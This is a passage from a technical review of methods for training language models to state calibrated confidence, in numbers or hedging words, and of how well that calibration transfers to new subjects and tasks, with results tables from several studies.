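| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone calibrated the model about as well as RLCR did on mathematics. On other tasks, it calibrated the model better than RLCR did but lowered AUROC below that of the untrained model. Most of the improvement in discrimination on those tasks came from reinforcement learning.

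Other researchers are changing what the model reports. In *RL-ARC* (2026), the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes training a continuous confidence signal instead of a written number, so the model would not have to sample each value.

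## What does it take for words such as "probably" to be calibrated?

A chatbot usually answers a question about a medical condition in prose, where phrases such as "it is likely that" express confidence. Such a phrase can be calibrated or miscalibrated only once someone reads it as a probability, because calibration compares a number with accuracy. Readers choose different probabilities for the same phrase, so a text that is calibrated for one reader may mislead another.

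### The same word, different readers

Language models and people mostly agree on how to order such phrases by likelihood. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the results with a synthesis of 20 studies of human readers. The order was the same, but the models' numbers were generally somewhat higher. The largest difference was for "possible", to which people assigned about 37% on average and the models about 51%.

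Suppose a model calls 100 claims "possible" and 37 of them are true. The word is then calibrated for the average person, who takes it to mean a 37% chance, but overconfident by 14 points for the average model, which assigns it 51%. The human figure is an average, and some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero while others take it to mean a chance near 50%.

A reader's own beliefs also affect how they interpret such words. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, told people and ten models that a speaker considered some statement "likely", "doubtful" and so on, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Seven of the models gave numbers much like people's. But whether the statement was actually true affected the models' answers far more than people's, although the question was only about the speaker's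 opinion.

An analyst can fit an external map from a model's phrases to numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called VOCAL, which gives each phrase the number that best predicts whether the model's answers are right and averages the numbers when an answer contains several phrases. If a model is right 60% of the time when it writes "very likely", the map will put that phrase near 60%. The fitted numbers differ substantially from human readings of the phrases. Someone who has the map can therefore estimate the model's reliability better, but everyone else still reads "very likely" in the ordinary way.

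### Correcting a text means rewriting it

A paragraph about a scientist may make ten claims, each with its own degree of confidence. Post hoc recalibration can adjust the confidence for any of them from 90% to 70%, but readers will see the correction only if someone also changes the wording.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) automates this. Three small language models rate how confident an answer sounds, and Platt scaling corrects the average rating. The system then looks up hedging phrases with ratings close to the corrected value, and another model rewrites the answer with them. The process worked best when it started from the agreement among 20 sampled answers instead. This version reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on the kind of question used to fit the scaling, and by 30% to 62% on other kinds. However, the answers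 were short, and the three models that rated the hedging phrases also judged the rewritten answers. Yeh and colleagues checked these models' ratings against human judgments, but the reported gains were measured with the models rather than with human readers.

An older approach trains the model to do the rewording. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) used BlenderBot, a chatbot that got only about 5% of trivia questions right. They first trained a separate predictor of confidence on the chatbot's internal states, which achieved an ECE of 0.018. A version that used only the question did almost as well, so the predictor may mostly have learned which questions were hard.

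They then fine-tuned the chatbot to restate its answer with the level of confidence set by a control marker. The system set the marker to confident when the predictor put the chance of a right answer above 37.5%, and to doubtful otherwise. The chatbot produces the wording, but the estimate behind it comes from outside the chatbot, which matters for whether the confidence counts as the model's own.

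On 3,793 test questions, the original chatbot gave 1,062 confident answers, of which 13.7% were right. The new system gave only 72, of which 38.9% were right. The improvement is large, but it came from hedging nearly everything, including roughly 165 right answers. Confident answers that are right 39% of the time would still mislead most readers. Mielke and colleagues sorted wording into a few categories without attaching probabilities to them, so they could not measure how far the new system's wording remained from calibration.

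### Scoring a text by its reader's forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's texts as linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if they enable that reader to make calibrated forecasts on related questions. Suppose doctors read a model's notes about patients and assign probabilities to possible diagnoses. If the diagnoses they give a 60% chance are right 60% of the time, the notes are calibrated for those doctors at that level.

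Formally, let *z* be the text, *x* a question the reader meets later, and *f*(*x*, *z*) the reader's forecast, which spreads probability over the possible answers. The simplest version of the definition requires, for every probability β,

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{top answer is right} \mid \text{reader gives it } \beta\bigr) = \beta.$$

A stricter version of the definition applies to the whole forecast rather than only its top answer. When forecasts meet it, readers can work out the average loss from each possible decision as accurately as if they knew the true probabilities. Both versions turn a page of prose into a set of forecasts, which the usual measures can score.

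Band and colleagues applied this to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They turned questions from TriviaQA into requests for a paragraph. For instance, a question about which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples became a request for a paragraph about that book.

The first training step, summary distillation, teaches the model to express uncertainty in its writing. For each of 10,000 requests, Llama wrote eight paragraphs, and Anthropic's Claude 2 merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight named *Treasure Island*, the merged paragraph might give that title 75% confidence. Fine-tuning on the merged paragraphs taught Llama to produce such statements in a single attempt. The confidence reflects how consistent the samples are, as in Hager and colleagues' recipe before they apply their map, so it can be high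 when most samples contain the same mistake.

The second step, reinforcement learning, trains the model for accuracy. After the model writes a paragraph, a simulated reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the right answer. If that answer is *Treasure Island*, the reward is −0.51 when the reader gives it 60% and −2.30 when the reader gives it 10%.

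Here the log score doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes, because the question fixes the right answer in advance. A paragraph that names an absurd book with 0% confidence also gives the right book no probability, so it gets the lowest possible reward. An unsure model does best by mentioning the plausible answers and dividing the reader's confidence among them appropriately.

Asking people for a forecast at every step would be far too slow, so Band and colleagues trained two models to imitate forecasts by Claude. One lists the answers that a paragraph suggests, and the other gives each a probability. Because the second model judges each answer separately, its probabilities need not add up to 1. A paragraph that led it to give every candidate 100% would earn the maximum log score without being informative. The reward therefore includes a penalty:

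$$R = \ln f_y - \lambda\,\Bigl|\,1 - \sum_{y'} f_{y'}\Bigr|,$$

where *f* with subscript *y* is the probability of the right answer. Inflating the forecasts until they add up to *Z* can gain at most ln *Z*, which is less than *Z* − 1 whenever *Z* exceeds 1. Any λ above 1 makes this unprofitable, and Band and colleagues used 5.

### Results, on familiar and new subjects

The main comparison was with a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning only to include the right answer. Four of the tests used questions from TriviaQA (trivia), Jeopardy (quiz show clues), SciQ (science exams), and BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts). Claude acted as the reader, with instructions to ignore what it already knew. In the fifth test, the models wrote biographies of 500 people, and Claude checked each factual claim against Wikipedia.

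| Test | Accuracy, trained for accuracy only | Accuracy, both steps | ECE, trained for accuracy only | ECE, first step | ECE, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

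Both steps reduced ECE on every test without lowering accuracy below that of the comparison model. But the comparison model is easy to beat on calibration because it writes without hedging. Band and colleagues therefore set the reader's confidence in it to 100%, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate.

Other methods that express uncertainty came closer. Having Claude merge eight new Llama paragraphs for every question gave an ECE of 0.112 on TriviaQA and 0.295 on SciQ. With a single paragraph per question, the trained model matched the TriviaQA result and clearly beat the SciQ one. GPT-4, with eight merged paragraphs as examples in its prompt and no further training, reached 0.119 on TriviaQA, 0.225 on SciQ and 0.281 on BioASQ. Its ECE on BioASQ was better than the trained Llama's. GPT-4 was also much more accurate.

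The improvement carried over to new subjects, but calibration on them was not always good. On BioASQ, the reader's confidence still differed from accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. The biographies are a harder test in another way, because training scored only the claim that answered the original question, whereas this test scored every factual claim in the paragraph. ECE on this test was less than half that of the comparison model. Band and colleagues attribute part of the higher accuracy to vaguer claims, which are more often true.

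### Do people read the text as the simulated reader does?

A model trained on a simulated reader's forecasts learns whatever wording produces good forecasts from that reader. If Claude takes "possible" to mean 50% and people take it to mean 35%, training could make the text calibrated for Claude and overconfident or underconfident for everyone else. The bias that Belem and colleagues found could also make a text look more informative than it is. If Claude's own knowledge affects its forecasts despite the instructions, Claude will tend to raise its confidence in true claims and lower it in false ones.

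Band and colleagues found that training on simulated forecasts also helped real readers. They had crowdworkers read three models' paragraphs on 1,008 TriviaQA questions. With these readers, ECE was 0.116 for the fully trained model, 0.163 after summary distillation alone, and 0.404 for the model trained only for accuracy. The fully trained model's ECE was similar, at 0.108, when Claude was the reader.

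The test provides less evidence about words such as "probably", because many of the trained model's confidence statements are percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. Band and colleagues also instructed the crowdworkers to read literally and gave them numerical examples. They chose 15 crowdworkers by a qualifying test and later dropped five whose answers agreed poorly with Claude's. Even so, the remaining crowdworkers' confidence after reading the fully trained model's paragraphs correlated at only 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 between crowdworkers on a small sample. Readers can therefore have similar calibration errors even when they interpret individual paragraphs differently.

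The biographies contained more verbal hedges, which Claude converted to probabilities using a short table based on a study of human readers. In the table, "probable" means 75% and "possible" means 30%. The resulting calibration error applies to a reader who interprets the hedges according to the table.

Training can also draw on how people interpret hedging phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of these interpretations to match phrases to a model's confidence. This avoids relying on a simulated reader, but an average interpretation can't suit every audience. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) represents each phrase as a distribution of probabilities. It took the distributions for radiologists' reports from a survey of radiologists and found that the reports were generally underconfident when they used terms like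 "possibly" and overconfident when they used terms like "likely".

The most direct evidence would be what people do after reading. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people, who read a text and an explanation and judged whether a person or an AI had written the text. People given explanations that had not yet been optimized were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Such data are slow to gather, since this set took four months and covered only one yes-or-no task.

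### A number after every sentence

Another solution for long texts is to use numbers instead of words. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence it writes. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with reference documents and rates its factuality, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards confidence that matches this rating. Readers don't have to interpret hedges, and software can filter out sentences with low confidence scores.

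Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on descriptions of people, places and things from WildHallucinations, a data set based on real chatbot conversations. They also tested it on biographies and on PopQA, which covers topics such as cities and films. The table shows results when the models scored fixed texts. Calibration error is a version of ECE for sentences that can be partly true, and the correlation measures how well confidence ranks sentences by factuality.

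| Method | WildHallucinations: error, correlation | Biographies: error, correlation | PopQA: error, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060, 0.09 | 0.241, 0.01 | 0.237, 0.05 |
| Agreement among sampled texts (LUQ) | 0.215, 0.57 | 0.295, 0.64 | 0.232, 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.152, 0.51 | 0.258, 0.56 | 0.259, 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.025, 0.57 | 0.042, 0.65 | 0.062, 0.63 |

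Reinforcement learning gave much better calibration than fine-tuning on examples, including on the two data sets it hadn't trained on. But its ranking of sentences was almost the same as that of LUQ, which compares several sampled texts and needs no training. An external map fitted to LUQ's scores might therefore have closed much of the gap in calibration. The trained model's clearer advantage is that it was about 20 times faster.

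Because the model chooses its own sentences, LoVeC's log score could reward deliberate falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for informative content and found that the texts stayed as long and as accurate as before. They didn't compare LoVeC with Band and colleagues' method because verbal hedges are hard to score automatically, so the experiments don't show whether readers would make better forecasts from LoVeC's numbers or from hedged prose.

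## How far does trained-in calibration carry over to new tasks?

The questions a model gets after training can differ from its training questions in three ways. The subject can change, say from school mathematics to medicine. The kind of question can change, for instance when the model has to find an answer in a document instead of working one out. Or the user can ask for confidence differently, for example by asking which of two questions the model is more likely to get right. A single test often combines these changes. For example, a medical exam may differ from a mathematics problem in both subject and kind of question.

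Earlier results on new questions were mixed. ConfTuner reduced the average calibration error on unseen data sets, but much of it remained. Rewarding Doubt improved calibration on medical questions but not on everyday reasoning. Lin and colleagues' GPT-3 did well on one new set of questions and badly on another.

### From mathematics and trivia to medicine and law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, studied new subjects and new ways of asking for confidence. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B using a method very similar to that of Hager and colleagues.

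The model answers each training question ten times. The researchers again use an accuracy curve to convert the agreement among its answers into a confidence label, but this time the label is a number instead of a phrase. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with up to ten options, eight matching answers out of ten might mean only a 35% chance of being right. The researchers shift each label at random by up to five points so that the model doesn't memorize a few fixed values.

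They trained the models on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA, separately and together. Training GPT-4.1-mini only on GSM8K lowered its ECE on new questions of that kind from 0.75 to 0.04. The table shows results after training on all three sets. Its last three rows cover subjects the models had not trained on. MetaMedQA contains clinical cases, LegalBench tests legal reasoning, and this version of TruthfulQA pairs each right answer with a common misconception.

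| Test | GPT-4.1-mini, ECE | GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC | Llama, ECE | Llama, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
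| TruthfulQA | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

Calibration improved on medicine and law, much more for Llama than for GPT-4.1-mini, but worsened on TruthfulQA for both models. AUROC rose in every case, although three of Llama's gains and GPT-4.1-mini's gain on law were small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvements came from better confidence estimates rather than better answers.

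The choice of training questions may explain the TruthfulQA result. The models often gave the same answer to a question all ten times, and Steyvers and colleagues dropped many of these questions, most of them easy, to get a wider spread of labels. GPT-4.1-mini answered only about a third of the remaining questions correctly, compared with about 80% of TruthfulQA. A model trained mostly on questions it gets wrong is likely to be underconfident on TruthfulQA.

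The same selection makes the improvement on mathematics look larger. GPT-4.1-mini was right on 21% of the selected problems, so an ECE of 0.75 implies an average confidence of about 96%. On the full set, its most common answer was right 46% of the time, so the same confidence would have been about 50 points too high instead of 75.

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on one of the three sets and tested it on another, in all six combinations. ECE fell by at least 0.31 every time, but AUROC rose clearly in only three cases. After training on mathematics, for example, the model's ECE on trivia fell from 0.41 to 0.10, while its AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.71. Much of the benefit therefore came from lower stated confidence, which post hoc recalibration could also have produced. Still, the model didn't simply repeat the confidence it had learned on mathematics. It was right on about 20%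 of the mathematics problems and 51% of the trivia questions, so stating 20% confidence on every trivia question would have left an ECE of about 0.3.

### Stating a number and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models to look at two questions, pick the one they are more confident about, and answer both. During training, the correct pick is the question on which the model's ten earlier answers agreed more. If the model had a single internal confidence estimate for each question, which it could either write down or use to compare questions, training on one task should improve its performance on the other.

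Training GPT-4.1-mini to compare its confidence on pairs of questions mostly did not improve its stated confidence on new subjects. The AUROC of its stated confidence was no higher than before on any of the three subjects, and its ECE improved only on law. Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether learning to state confidence as a number improved the model's comparisons, using pairs in which it got one question right and the other wrong. After this training, GPT-4.1-mini picked the question it got right in 74% of medicine pairs, up from 66%. The changes in law, from 70% to 74%, and on TruthfulQA, from 47% to 44%, were within the range of chance.

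The TruthfulQA figures are hard to reconcile with a single confidence estimate. The share of correct picks is roughly comparable to AUROC, and the same model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 on TruthfulQA. The model would therefore have chosen much better by stating its confidence for each question and picking the question with the higher number. In medicine, though, the two figures nearly matched, at 0.75 and 0.74.

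Training on both skills together worked better. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE was 0.15 in both medicine and law, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 after training on numbers alone. Its comparisons also improved. On TruthfulQA its ECE was 0.13, still above the original 0.10. Llama's ECE reached 0.05 in medicine and 0.03 in law, but its comparisons on new subjects were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone. Joint training presumably also gave the models more examples, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

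*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that CalibSFT helps whether a model gives its confidence as a word, a digit or a probability. But the researchers trained a separate model for each format, so the results don't show whether training on one format carries over to another.

### Working out an answer and looking one up

The benefit can disappear when the kind of task changes. *Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, divides tasks into two families: reasoning tasks, where the model must work something out, and retrieval and copying tasks, where it must find an answer and reproduce it. Confidence training on some tasks carried over to others in the same family, and in reasoning tasks it often improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Training on one family made both calibration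 and accuracy worse on the other.

The paper's explanation is that confidence means something different in each family of tasks. When a model reports a contract's expiry date, copying the date is easy, so the main risk is taking it from the wrong clause. In a mathematics problem, all the necessary information is given, and the risk lies in the reasoning steps. Learning to lower its confidence after long, hesitant reasoning therefore doesn't teach a model to recognize when it may have used the wrong clause.

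The proposed fix separates uncertainty about the reasoning from uncertainty about where the evidence is. With this separation, ordinary fine-tuning on examples carried over between the families again. Someone who needs a single number would have to combine the two estimates. If the model is 80% sure it found the right clause and 90% sure it reasoned correctly from it, and the two risks are independent, there is a 72% chance it did both.

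Steyvers and colleagues' results only partly fit this division. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on school mathematics dropped from 21% to 6% after training on trivia alone, which looks like training on one family of tasks harming performance on another. But Llama's accuracy fell only from 30% to 27%, and both models' calibration on mathematics improved. Recalling trivia from memory may not belong in the same family as finding an answer in a document.

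There is more evidence that calibration transfers between reasoning tasks. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned two small models on about 750 school mathematics problems with confidence labels. Calibration and accuracy also improved on harder mathematics and on school science questions. When their confidence was low, the models wrote longer answers and checked their own work, although no training example showed this.

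### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) elicits a reasoning model's confidence both before and after it works on a problem, because the model has more information afterward. Suppose the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts. Before it starts, the best confidence is 25% on every attempt. Once it has an answer, the best confidence is close to 100% for the two right answers and close to zero for the six wrong ones, provided the model can distinguish them.

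During reinforcement learning, Finlay and colleagues therefore compare the early confidence with the success rate of the group of attempts, and the final confidence with the result of the individual attempt. Both rewards use the squared error and, as in RLCR, correct answers earn a further reward. The early confidence must first be trained alone for 100 to 400 steps. It varies little between attempts at the same question, so its reward also varies little, and the other rewards would otherwise outweigh it.

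Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters were trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Their final confidence was then measured on new mathematics problems and three other question sets: GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (short factual questions that both models got right only about 5% of the time). The table gives ECE, with RLCR trained under the same conditions for comparison.

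| Test | 7B, before | 7B, RLCR | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, before | 30B, RLCR | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

CALIBER also had a lower ECE than three other methods in all but one case. On SimpleQA, a simplified version of DCPO gave the larger model an ECE of 0.374. Even with CALIBER, the models were badly overconfident on these questions. Their final confidence averaged about 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger.

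Lower calibration error did not always come with better discrimination. The smaller model's ECE on GPQA fell by more than three quarters, but its AUROC was 0.584 before training and 0.585 after. On TriviaQA, the larger model's AUROC rose from 0.597 to 0.857, so training on mathematics also made its confidence much better at separating correct from incorrect answers to factual questions.

Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether the choice of targets mattered. Calibration was worse on all three new datasets at both model sizes. For example, the larger model's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.111 to 0.256. The researchers suggest that the early confidence helps because it makes the model estimate how solvable a question is before choosing an approach.

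The larger model's results are evidence against that suggestion. Its early confidence averaged 93% on mathematics and 88% on SimpleQA, a drop of 5 points, while its accuracy dropped by 77 points. It had hardly learned to judge solvability, and nearly all the adjustment in its confidence came after the reasoning. The smaller model's early confidence fell more, from 75% to 37%.

Other reward-based methods also do worse when the model moves from mathematics to factual questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR and with DCPO, then tested it on five sets of mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions. With RLCR, average ECE rose from 0.105 on mathematics to 0.354 on facts, and AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.666. With DCPO, ECE rose from 0.139 to 0.483 and AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.624. On the factual questions,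 both methods still beat the untrained model's stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.638 and an AUROC of 0.580.

### A general signal, or a sense of difficulty?

Calibration carries over only in part, perhaps because of what the model learned in training. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, it may have learned to express an internal signal of whether its answer was right, or it may have learned cues about difficulty, such as the topic, the size of the numbers or the style of the question.

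If a model's confidence comes from a general signal of correctness, it should separate right answers from wrong ones on any subject, including among several attempts at the same question. The model should also be able to use that signal to compare questions as well as to state numbers. If the model has instead learned which cues mark hard questions, its confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones only where those cues still mark hard questions. It should then give about the same confidence to every attempt at one question, and that confidence should predict other models' errors almost as well as its own.

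Calibration error on a new subject is poor evidence either way, because both explanations predict it. Suppose a model has a perfectly general signal that is strong for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, whatever the subject. If the model is right 30% of the time in training, the probability that an answer with a strong signal is right is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63,$$

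and for a weak signal it is about 0.10. On an easier subject, where the model is right 80% of the time, the same signals mean 94% and 50%. A model that keeps writing 63% and 10% now has an ECE of 0.34, although its AUROC is 0.80 on both subjects. So underconfidence on easy tests and overconfidence on hard ones, the pattern that Michael and colleagues found in current models, can appear even when the signal itself carries over perfectly.

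Discrimination is better evidence, and it usually shrinks on new subjects without disappearing. Some of the remaining discrimination clearly doesn't come from the question alone. Before reasoning about TriviaQA questions, CALIBER's larger model gave an average confidence of 90% when it went on to answer correctly and 89% when it didn't. Afterwards, the averages were 80% and 53%. The model must have used something in its reasoning or its answer, though not necessarily a hidden signal. In one of Finlay and colleagues' examples, the model lowers its confidence from 80% to 30% after writing that it is guessing a town's founding date and is "really not confident", so anyone who read the reasoning could have done the same.

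Jang and colleagues found similar calibration whether their model gave its confidence before or after reasoning, and they conclude that the model relies on internal uncertainty. One would also expect this result from a model that judges difficulty from the question.

Several other findings count against a single general signal. Learning to state confidence as a number did little to improve comparisons. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal states for information about their later confidence. Predictors that used this information carried over between similar data sets, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. A model might therefore have several signals that each work within one kind of task, which would also fit the two families in *Confidence is Not Universal*.

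Evidence from predictors that can't read a model's internal states supports the difficulty explanation. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a single separate confidence predictor that rates answers from many models. Its average AUROC was 0.86 on models whose answers it had trained on and 0.81 on 13 models it had never seen. Most of what it learned must therefore apply to many models, such as which questions are hard or which answers look wrong. This shows that good discrimination on new data is possible without a signal private to the model, though not that trained-in confidence works the same way.

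Cues about difficulty can also mislead. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that knows little history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that has learned only that the model is weak at history will wrongly expect it to fail on Lincoln. Ni and colleagues' results on facts may show the opposite mistake, where a model expects to succeed on questions it gets wrong. With RLCR, average confidence was 32% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, and 70% on PopQA, which asks about single facts, while accuracy was 13% and 22% respectively. Perhaps training on mathematics had taught the model that questions with many steps are hard, but the number of steps doesn't indicate how obscure a fact is. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since confidence was only 57% on SQuAD, which also has single-step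 questions, and accuracy there was 31%.

Even within mathematics, trained confidence can fall much less than accuracy when problems get harder. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compared an RLCR-trained model's results on two sets of problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Across eight sets of other questions, average confidence tracked accuracy only weakly, with a correlation of 0.51. Adding CalibSFT raised the correlation to 0.73.

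Difficulty cues probably explain much of the transfer between similar tasks, but the change in confidence after reasoning shows that they can't explain all of it. A sharper test would measure AUROC only among repeated answers to the same question, using questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. This holds difficulty constant, so any discrimination that remains on a new subject must come from the answer, the reasoning behind it or the model's internal state.

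## Which holds up better when the two are compared directly?

Most studies of trained-in calibration compare a model only with itself before training, so they don't show whether an analyst could have done as well without changing the model. Two groups compared training with separate confidence predictors. Damani and colleagues found that a model's own trained confidence carried over to new tasks better than a predictor's, while Ni and colleagues found that a predictor's carried over much better. Their results are closer on discrimination than on calibration, and most of the disagreement comes from differences in average confidence.

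### A trained model against a second model

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the passages needed to answer each question. They trained one copy with RLCR, and it wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. They trained the other only for correctness.

The researchers then estimated the second copy's confidence from outside. The most powerful methods were two classifiers, each another full copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to read a question and its solution and predict whether the answer was right. One minimized log loss and the other squared error. A simpler linear probe used the model's final internal state. The table also includes the answer's average token probability and the confidence the second copy stated when asked.

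| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other data sets | AUROC, six other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training for correctness | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Classifier, log loss | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, squared error | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
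| Stated, after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR had the lowest ECE on both HotpotQA, the training task, and the new tasks, and it didn't need a second large model. Its accuracy was 62.1% on HotpotQA and 56.2% on the new tasks, compared with 63.0% and 53.9% for the copy trained only for correctness.

RLCR's lead in ECE on new tasks, 0.21 against 0.24 for the log-loss classifier, depends on a single data set. On SimpleQA, where both copies of the model were right about 12% of the time, RLCR had an ECE of 0.34 and the classifier had 0.64. Across the other five data sets, RLCR averaged 0.18 and the classifier 0.16. RLCR's advantage in discrimination is much more consistent, as it had a higher AUROC than the classifier on all six data sets.

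Giving every answer the same confidence provides a baseline for these scores. On new questions of the kind used in training, the copy trained only for correctness was right 46% of the time. Assigning 46% confidence to every answer it gave on the six other data sets would have produced an average ECE of 0.24, the same as the log-loss classifier's, and a Brier score of about 0.25, slightly better than the classifier's 0.27. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21. The classifier's confidence was therefore of little use on new tasks, while RLCR's was informative.

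An external map fitted to that copy's stated confidence would have produced something close to this constant forecast. The copy almost always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, and its AUROC of 0.50 means that its confidence separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. Token probability was more promising. On HotpotQA, the training task, its AUROC was higher than RLCR's, and Platt scaling could have removed much of its calibration error without changing the ranking. Platt scaling fits only two parameters, yet it might have come close to RLCR on that task. On the other data sets, token probability fell well behind RLCR on average, although it ranked answers better on both sets of mathematics problems.

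### Training on mathematics instead

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. They also tried a supervised warm-up, in which the model first trained on 500 worked examples. The base model generated the solutions, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, generated the analyses of their uncertainty. Without the warm-up, RLCR's uncertainty analyses in mathematics were generic and seldom mentioned particular steps of the solution.

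| Source of confidence | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, five other data sets | AUROC, five other data sets | Accuracy, five other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, log loss | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 52.5% |
| Classifier, squared error | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 52.5% |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 50.9% |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 43.8% |

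On mathematics, the classifiers discriminated much better than plain RLCR and were equally well calibrated. With the warm-up, RLCR discriminated as well as the classifiers there and gave the best confidence estimates on other tasks, but its accuracy on those other tasks was seven points lower than plain RLCR's.

The researchers read the model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told it not to use arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit picked up from mathematics. The new prompt also raised ECE to 0.21 and lowered AUROC to 0.62, perhaps because a stray number is an easy mistake to recognize.

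RLCR's lead on new tasks also depends on the written analysis. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip it, ECE on the six other data sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the log-loss classifier's. The analysis made responses about two-thirds longer, so RLCR used more computation per answer than the model whose solutions the classifier read.

Damani and colleagues also let classifiers read the analysis, by training them on RLCR's responses with the confidence number deleted. On the training task, this improved small classifiers, but those with 7 billion parameters did about as well when trained on ordinary solutions. A large enough classifier can apparently find signs of an error without the analysis, at least on familiar questions.

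### Do confidences in rival answers add up?

A model's confidence in conflicting answers to one question should total no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If a model assigns 60%, 50% and 30% confidence to three different dates for the same event, the total is 140%, so the model must be overconfident in at least one of them.

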